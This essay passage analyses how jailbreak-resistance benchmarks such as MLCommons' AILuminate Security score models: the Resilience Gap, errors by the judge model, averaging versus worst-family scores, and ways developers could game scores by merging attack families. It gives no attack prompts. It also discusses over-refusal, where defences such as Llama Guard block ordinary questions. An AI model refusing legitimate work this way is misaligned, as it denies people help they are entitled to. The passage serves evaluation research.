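### The Resilience Gap

In October 2025 MLCommons added a test with jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 prompts covering the 12 hazards and sent them to each system twice, first unchanged and then rewritten with every attack tactic in their collection. The same judge, a single language model this time, assessed both sets of responses. The main result is

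Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack

They tested 39 open-weight text models, mostly by working down a popular public ranking and skipping any that failed to run. On average, the share of safe responses fell 19.8 percentage points, from 79.9% to 60.1%. The table gives the average over all 39 models for five of the hazards.

| Hazard | Safe without attacks | Safe under attack | Resilience Gap |
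|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 points |
| Intellectual property | 88.1% | 65.9% | 22.3 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |
| All 12 hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |

Sexual content has the smallest gap of the 12 hazards and also the lowest share of safe responses under attack. The systems were already answering many of those requests without an attack, so the attacks had less effect. Hate has the largest gap, yet only three hazards scored higher under attack. Goel and colleagues report the scores with and without attacks as well as the gap.

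MLCommons also converts both scores to grades on the AILuminate scale. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the boundaries as 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% unsafe responses, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. The average system is therefore Good without attacks and Fair under attack. All 39 systems scored lower under attack, and 35 lost at least one grade. Six of those lost two grades, including five that went from Good to Poor. No system was graded above Good under attack.

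A smaller test covered five models that accept images as well as text. Their average share of safe responses fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, but the test used only two tactics. One of these always worked against one system and never worked against another, so an average across systems doesn't describe either one.

### How the attacks are combined

Every tactic is applied to every prompt, and the score under attack is the share of all responses that are safe. Each tactic therefore has the same weight. If each tactic counts as an attack family, the score is both the family average and the pooled average.

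Goel and colleagues acknowledge the effect of this choice. A few tactics did most of the damage, and including weaker ones dampened their effect on the score. Suppose there are 19 tactics, the highest number that the paper mentions. A system gives unsafe responses to 15.4% of prompts under 18 of them and to every prompt under the nineteenth. Its overall rate is

(18 × 15.4 + 100) / 19 = 19.9%

That is a Good, the best grade any of the 39 systems earned under attack, and the system's minimum-family score is zero.

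The real results varied enough to make this a practical concern. Every tactic but the weakest lowered at least one system's share of safe responses by more than 30 points. Under every tactic but the strongest, at least one system did better than it had without any attack. By comparison, the average scores for the 12 hazards under attack all lie between 53% and 66%. In these results as a whole, averaging over tactics hides much more variation than averaging over hazards, which hides fairly little.

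Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not a risk assessment. They give the usual argument for a worst-case score, that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and add that by this reasoning any number of unsafe responses above zero could mean nearly the same risk. They wanted the grades to push developers to improve against known kinds of attack. An average suits that purpose reasonably well because progress against any of these attacks raises it, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is safe to expose to attackers.

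The paper does chart results by tactic, but it identifies the tactics only by number and keeps the systems anonymous. MLCommons wants to avoid helping attackers, and it told the owners of the tested systems about the attacks privately. A minimum for each system wouldn't reveal which tactic produced it. The test already records a verdict for every combination of system, prompt and tactic, so MLCommons could calculate the minimum-family score and the per-prompt worst case without running anything new.

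### A judge that errs more under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* argues that using one judge for both sets of responses isolates the effect of the attacks. This is true only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both sets, and the published figures suggest that it doesn't.

Goel and colleagues checked the judge on 921 examples rewritten with the attack tactics. It missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of safe responses when there is no attack, because it called only 20.1% of all responses unsafe in that case, and a 29.7% error rate on safe responses would have made that total higher.

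The correction for a faulty judge from the section on worst-group accuracy gives an idea of the size of the problem. Under attack, the judge called 39.9% of responses unsafe, and the corrected rate is

(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 19%

The rate without attacks can't be corrected in the same way, because nobody has published the judge's error rates on plain prompts. Some of the 19.8-point gap probably comes from the judge's errors, and the share could be large. The 19% figure is rough, because the check was small and its mix of responses may differ from the full test's. MLCommons says the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

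### The 2026 releases

MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 of the jailbreak benchmark in February. This version focuses on single-message attacks. It starts from a taxonomy, a systematic classification of attacks, because MLCommons considered ad hoc collections too hard to justify. The classification matters for a score that weights tactics equally, because counting near-copies of one attack as separate tactics would give that attack extra weight.

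The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, also from 2026, still averages over attacks but runs each one with the settings that work best overall. The two rates quoted in the first section give it a Resilience Gap of 7.6 points, compared with 19.8 in the first release. The first release covered only open-weight models, and the smaller gap is evidence that models have become more resistant only if the two releases used comparable systems, attacks and judges.

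## Weighting the weakest family in an overall score

MLCommons first graded systems by their worst hazard and later by all their responses together. A tester can also combine the two approaches in a mixed score. For a weight w between 0 and 1,

S = (1 − w) × family average + w × minimum-family score

The weight has a practical meaning. Suppose every attacker makes one attempt. A share w of them know which family works best and use it, and the others pick a family at random. The system resists the random attackers at a rate of (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k and the informed ones at a rate of min(r₁, …, rₖ). Its expected resistance over all attackers is then

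(1 − w) × (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k + w × min(r₁, …, rₖ)

which is S. With w = 0.3, the narrow Defence A from the first section scores 0.7 × 82.6 + 0.3 × 20 = 63.8%, and the broader Defence B scores 78.1%.

A tester can therefore choose w by estimating how many attackers know the weak spot. The share will probably jump once somebody publishes a working jailbreak. Damage matters too. Suppose only 5% of attackers are informed, but each of their successes does ten times as much harm as anyone else's. Expected harm is then proportional to

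0.05 × 10 × (1 − minimum) + 0.95 × (1 − average)

and the minimum should get a weight of 0.5 / 1.45, or about 0.34.

The overall score S doesn't account for attackers who try every family on every prompt. A tester who expects many of them can add the per-prompt worst case as a third term with its own weight. Sampling error biases the minimum downward, and S inherits that bias multiplied by w, the minimum's weight.

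### What a point of improvement is worth

If a developer raises resistance to one family by a point, the average rises by 1/k of a point, which adds (1 − w)/k to S. If that family is the weakest and remains so, the minimum also rises by a point, which adds another w. With five families and w = 0.3, a one-point gain adds 0.44 to S if it is on the weakest family and 0.14 if it is on any other. The same gain would raise the plain average by 0.2 for any family, and would raise the minimum by 1 for the weakest family and 0 for any other.

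A developer can raise S fastest by working on the weakest family, unless gaining a point there takes more than 1 + kw/(1 − w) times as much effort as gaining a point elsewhere, where k is the number of families. At w = 0.3, this ratio is 3.1 for five families and 9.6 for 20. Adding families to a benchmark without changing w therefore pushes developers harder towards the weakest one, whether or not the benchmark's designers intend it.

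The extra reward for improving the weakest family stops once its score reaches the next lowest. Defence A could gain 77 points on family 5 before reaching that limit. Defence B could gain only two, and would then have to improve families 2 and 5 together to keep raising the minimum. Raising both by a point would add 0.58 to S, or 0.29 per point gained.

The weight w given to the minimum in a mixed score S also determines which tradeoffs are worth making. A change that raises the average by a points and lowers the minimum by b points improves S only if (1 − w) × a is greater than w × b. At w = 0.3, the average has to gain at least 0.43 points for each point the minimum loses. Dai and colleagues faced this kind of tradeoff when longer training raised their average ratio but lowered their worst one.

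### When the ranking changes

Suppose one system leads on the average by a points and another leads on the minimum by b points. The two mixed scores are equal at

w = a / (a + b)

and the system with the better minimum leads at any higher weight. Defence A leads B by 3.6 points on the average and trails by 56 on the minimum, so B overtakes it at w = 3.6 / 59.6, or about 0.06. Anyone who thinks that more than 6% of attackers know the weakest family should prefer B.

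For the 2017 competition between image attacks and defences, the accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues published give these mixed scores:

| Defence | Average (w = 0) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 95.3% | 87.0% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| iyswim | 92.4% | 85.6% | 78.9% | 72.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 85.0% | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| erko | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 82.6% | 74.2% | 65.8% |
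| Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% | 77.1% |

Moraes's entry, 24th in the official ranking, overtakes the winner once w exceeds about 0.16. At w = 0.3 the winner is fifth of these six. Moraes might not have won the contest under that rule, because the published table omits the entries ranked 6th to 23rd, and one of them could have combined a higher average with a decent worst score. The entrants had also built their defences to do well on an average, so some would probably have submitted something else if the rules had used a mixed score.

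The weight matters less when the gap between the models' minimum scores is small. In Niloy and Rahaman's test of open language models, Llama 3 8B led Gemma 2 9B by 8.8 points on the average and trailed by 8 on the minimum. Gemma's overall score overtakes Llama's only when w, the weight on the minimum, reaches 0.52.

### Can strength in one family make up for weakness in another?

People who design economic and social indices have argued about this for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses the term compensability for when a large enough advantage on one criterion can offset a disadvantage on another. In its example, two countries are measured on inequality, environmental damage, income and unemployment. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although living conditions in the two countries would be very different.

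An average lets a gain on one attack family fully offset an equal loss on another, a minimum allows no offsetting, and the mixed score allows some. With five families and a weight of w = 0.3 on the minimum, a system that resists 20% of attacks from its weakest family can score at most 64.8%, even if it resists every attack from the other four, compared with 84% under the plain average.

The handbook also points out that weights in an average are rates of exchange, although people usually read them as measures of importance. The mixed score is easy to misread in this way. With five families and a w of 0.3, the weakest family has a total weight of 44% rather than 30%, because it also counts in the average, and each of the others has 14%.

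Averaging also assumes what the handbook calls preference independence, meaning that the trade-off between two indicators doesn't depend on the values of the others. The handbook questions this assumption for environmental indices, because several air pollutants together can damage plants more than the sum of their separate effects. The assumption seems even less plausible for attack families. Better resistance to family 1 helps a lot if all the families are about equally strong, but it does nothing against an informed attacker who can already succeed with family 5. This is the main theoretical reason to give the minimum some weight.

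### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which combines measures of a country's health, education and income, is the best-known index to limit how far a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from the arithmetic mean of the three to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. UNDP's reason was that people need health, education and income together, so a surplus of one shouldn't fully replace another. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) shows the effect with invented numbers. A country with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same arithmetic mean as one with 0.5 on all three, but its geometric mean is 0.36 instead of 0.5. The switch had only a moderate effect on the rankings.

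NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), a post from a development research institute at New York University, defends the new Human Development Index formula by arguing that a country gains most from improving whatever it has least of. The economist Martin Ravallion replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010). He agreed that the old formula's perfect substitution was dubious, but objected that the new one substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

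Ravallion also objects more generally to the rates at which the Human Development Index (HDI) trades one component against another. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The answer was 51 cents per person per year for Zimbabwe and about $9,000 for the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that a tiny increase offset the loss of a year of life. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion adds that most users of the index won't notice this.

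Under a geometric mean, raising resistance to one attack family from 1% to 2% exactly offsets a fall from 98% to 49% on another, because the first change doubles the product and the second halves it. Few people would consider that an even trade. The mixed score's trade-off is at least known in advance. With five families and w = 0.3, a one-point gain on the weakest family offsets a loss of about three points on another, as long as the same family remains weakest.

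### Other scoring rules

The table compares several rules on the two invented defences.

| Rule | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Family average | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Geometric mean | 71.5% | 79.0% |
| Mixed score, w = 0.3 | 63.8% | 78.1% |
| Smoothed minimum (p = −5) | 27.6% | 78.8% |
| Minimum | 20% | 76% |
| Pass mark of 75% in every family | Fail | Pass |

Every rule except the average puts B first, so the choice between them depends on how they behave in less convenient cases.

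If failures are independent across families, the product of the resistance rates equals the per-prompt worst-case score, so the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that score. It also needs no weight. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, and results close to zero distort it nearly as much. If Defence A's resistance to family 5 fell from 2% to 0.2%, which with 500 prompts is a change from ten resisted attacks to one, its geometric mean would drop from 45% to 28%. UNDP had the same problem and lowered the minimum income on its scale from $163 to $100 in 2011 to keep poor countries' scores away from zero.

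A smoothed minimum is a mean that leans towards the lowest values. UNDP's material describes the general family:

Mₚ = ((r₁ᵖ + … + rₖᵖ) / k)^(1/p)

The smoothed minimum equals the ordinary average at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. At p = −5, an extra point on family 5 raises Defence A's overall score by about 1.4 points, while an extra point on any other family adds almost nothing. Defence B's families are nearly level, so an extra point adds 0.25 on the weakest family and 0.16 on the strongest. This avoids the sudden change in incentives that the plain minimum creates when a different family becomes the weakest. But p has no simple interpretation in terms of attackers, so it's hard to justify choosing −5 over −2.

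Pass marks are simple to explain and suit decisions about whether to release a system. Dai and colleagues define a version with a separate threshold for each attack, so a tester can set a lower one for attacks that no system resists well. However, pass marks give developers no reason to improve beyond them, and a small change in the mark can change the result. Defence B passes at 75%, but both defences fail at 77%. Chance also has a large effect. If a system truly resists 90% of attacks in each of ten families, and is tested on 50 independent prompts per family with a pass mark of 85%, it will fail in at least one family about 73% of the time.

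The OECD describes a looser rule that counts the indicators above a threshold and subtracts the number below it, which again lets strong families compensate for a weak one. With a threshold of 77%, Defences A and B each score above it on four families and below it on one, so they tie, although A scores 20% on its weakest family and B scores 76%.

Another option is to rank systems by the minimum and use the average to break ties. Exact ties almost never happen, so in practice the average would hardly count, and a system with a minimum of 76.1% would beat one with 76.0% whatever else they did. Treating small differences as ties seems like the obvious repair, but it can make the ranking circular. Take three systems and call any minimums within 4 points of each other a tie:

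| System | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 90% |
| Y | 73% | 85% |
| Z | 76% | 80% |

The ranking is circular because X beats Y on the average, Y beats Z on the average, and Z beats X on the minimum. Sorting the minimums into fixed bands, such as 70% to 75%, removes the circularity. It can put two systems with nearly equal minimums in different bands, but that is a smaller problem.

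For most public comparisons, the mixed score seems the better choice, mainly because readers can argue about w in plain terms. They can also check how much the result depends on w. The handbook recommends recalculating an index with different weights, formulas and lists of indicators, and publishing the resulting range of ranks. For a mixed score, a tester could simply publish the values of w at which the order changes.

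### One attack that breaks everything

A minimum score can't rank systems if one attack defeats them all. Dai and colleagues' image benchmark comes close to this. Even the highest worst-case ratios were near zero, so the small gaps between them are of little use in choosing a model.

The mixed score still works fairly well when every system has a minimum of zero. S is then (1 − w) times the average, so systems rank by their averages, and developers still have a strong incentive to fix the shared weakness. But the score no longer exposes other narrow defences, because a system's second-weakest family counts no more than its strongest. A tester can partly restore this ability with a tail average over several of the strongest attacks, or with a competitiveness ratio, which allows for attacks that no system resists well.

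Removing the attack that no available system resists would also restore the ranking, but it would be a poor solution if real attackers can use it. Buyers would no longer see that every system is vulnerable to that attack, which is probably the most useful thing they could learn from the test.

### Who draws up the list of families

Splitting a family can lower the minimum score but can't raise it. The family's resistance rate is a weighted average of its parts' rates, so at least one part must be at or below the old rate. Merging has the opposite effect, so a developer who controls the list of families can easily hide a weakness by merging a weak family with a stronger one.

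Suppose Defence A's developer merges families 1 and 5, which have equal numbers of prompts. The merged family has a resistance rate of 59.5%, which replaces 20% as A's minimum. With w = 0.3, A's mixed score rises from 63.8% to 79.7%. The same merger raises B's score only from 78.1% to 78.9%, so A now scores higher than B, although neither defence has changed.

Two rules prevent most of this. Someone other than the developer should set the list of families before testing, and each family's score should be the resistance rate against its strongest attack, not the average across its attacks. Under the second rule, the merged family would still score 20%. By contrast, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025), the HDI still uses an arithmetic mean within education because progress in children's schooling can reasonably make up for low schooling among adults. That reasoning doesn't apply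 to variants of an attack, since an attacker can choose the variant as well as the family.

Near-duplicate attack families distort the average but not the minimum. The usual check is to look for families whose results are highly correlated across systems, but the OECD warns against relying on statistics alone. In one index of how far firms had moved online, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but it wasn't obvious that they measured the same thing. Two attack families might likewise have correlated results on today's systems only because no developer has yet built a defence against just one of them. A tester should merge two families only if they work in the same way.

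The list also needs a check for results that depend on one entry. For the two invented defences at w = 0.3, leaving out any one of the first four families keeps B ahead, but leaving out family 5 puts A ahead by about 19 points. The ranking therefore depends on whether family 5 belongs on the list, and readers should know that.

If the list of attack families is public, a developer can also game the minimum score by training against each family in turn, though this takes more work than gaming an average. Testers usually respond by including a held-out family that they replace from time to time. Scores from different editions of the test are then no longer comparable, so a tester may want to keep a fixed public part for tracking progress and report the hidden part separately.

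### Mild and serious harms

A minimum score across attack families doesn't reflect how harmful the material obtained by the attacks is. Suppose half the requests in a test are for mildly harmful material and half for seriously harmful material. In the weights below, one serious success counts as much as ten mild ones.

| | Family P | Family Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success on mild requests | 40% | 5% |
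| Success on serious requests | 0% | 20% |
| Resistance, unweighted | 80% | 87.5% |
| Resistance, weighted by severity | 96.4% | 81.4% |

Without severity weights, P is the weakest family, and a mixed score directs the developer to work on it. With them, Q is the weakest. To get the weighted figure, write vᵢ for the severity of request i and xᵢⱼ = 1 if the system resists family j on it, and calculate

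weighted resistance to family j = (v₁x₁ⱼ + … + vₙxₙⱼ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

Somebody has to choose the severities, and the OECD handbook calls weights value judgments whatever method produces them. In one method, experts distribute a fixed number of points among the categories. This works for about ten or twelve categories at most, and experts sometimes give points for urgency when asked to judge importance. The choice of weights can matter a lot. In the handbook's example, a technology index, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from experts' pairwise comparisons.

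The factor of ten in the table is just as debatable. A tester who can't defend such a number could publish one mixed score for the most serious requests and another for the rest. The tester then wouldn't have to decide how many insults are as bad as one working recipe for a poison, but readers would have two rankings.

### Does training for the minimum give a broader defence?

A score affects defences only if developers act on it, and many will build it into their training. An objective without a minimum term can leave a defence weak against one family of attacks, as AlcaTRAz shows. Reš and colleagues searched for a punctuation rule that minimised the sum of the judge's scores over all their training prompts, plus a small penalty for making prompts longer. A three-point reduction in the score for a cipher attack counted as much as a three-point reduction for random search. The search could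 therefore find a rule with a low total even though random search attacks still worked.

Adding the highest family score to that sum would have directed more effort at the random search attack. That effort would have helped only if some arrangement of punctuation works against the attack, and there is reason to doubt that one does. When Reš and colleagues scored safety and usefulness together, RA-LLM, a rival defence that drops random parts of the prompt, narrowly beat AlcaTRAz on random search and three other attacks. A developer can use a minimum term to find the weakest family, but sometimes needs a different defence to improve it.

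Training directly on a maximum loss had mixed results in the experiments from earlier sections. It beat training on the average for Sagawa and colleagues' groups and for Maini and colleagues' handwritten digits, but not for Maini and colleagues' photographs, and it did little to improve Dai and colleagues' worst ratio.

These results support the modest claim that training on the maximum loss can raise the minimum score over a list the developer already has. Sagawa's groups and Maini's perturbation types were all in the training data. The results don't show whether the same pressure makes a defence more robust to families off the list. A leave-one-family-out test with and without the minimum term would check this directly.

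### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request has a resistance rate of 100% in every family, so it gets a perfect score under all the rules above. Reš and colleagues' comparison includes a real defence that comes close to this. On their scale from 0 to 10, a good defence scores low on attacks and high on ordinary questions.

| Defence | Attacks | Ordinary questions | Combined change |
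|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 8.62 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 | −2.17 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 5.70 | −2.25 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 8.28 | +0.79 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 | +1.90 |

Llama Guard, a classifier that blocks unsafe content, gave by far the most protection against attacks but made the models nearly useless for ordinary questions. Reš and colleagues say this result may reflect their settings, and they don't generalise from it. Goal Prioritization, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, made the models much less useful and added little protection.

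The last column adds the improvement on attacks to the change on ordinary questions, following Reš and colleagues' formula. It penalises Llama Guard heavily, but the sum is also compensatory, so a gain on attacks can offset a loss on ordinary questions. A system that scored 0 on everything would get 6.65 − 8.62 = −1.97, which is worse than having no defence. That result depends on how vulnerable the undefended models were. If their attack score had been 9.5, the same system would have gained 0.88 and counted as an improvement.

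Treating usefulness as one more family in the mixed score doesn't solve the problem either. A system that scored 100% on five attack families and 0% on usefulness would still get an S of 58.3% at w = 0.3, not far below Defence A's 63.8%. It is safer for the tester to set a separate limit on the rate of over-refusal and rank only the systems that stay within it.

The harmless requests in that test need to be hard enough to reveal over-refusal. Reš and colleagues used short questions from Quora, and they note that they didn't run dedicated over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench. A system could pass a test made up of such easy questions and still refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose.
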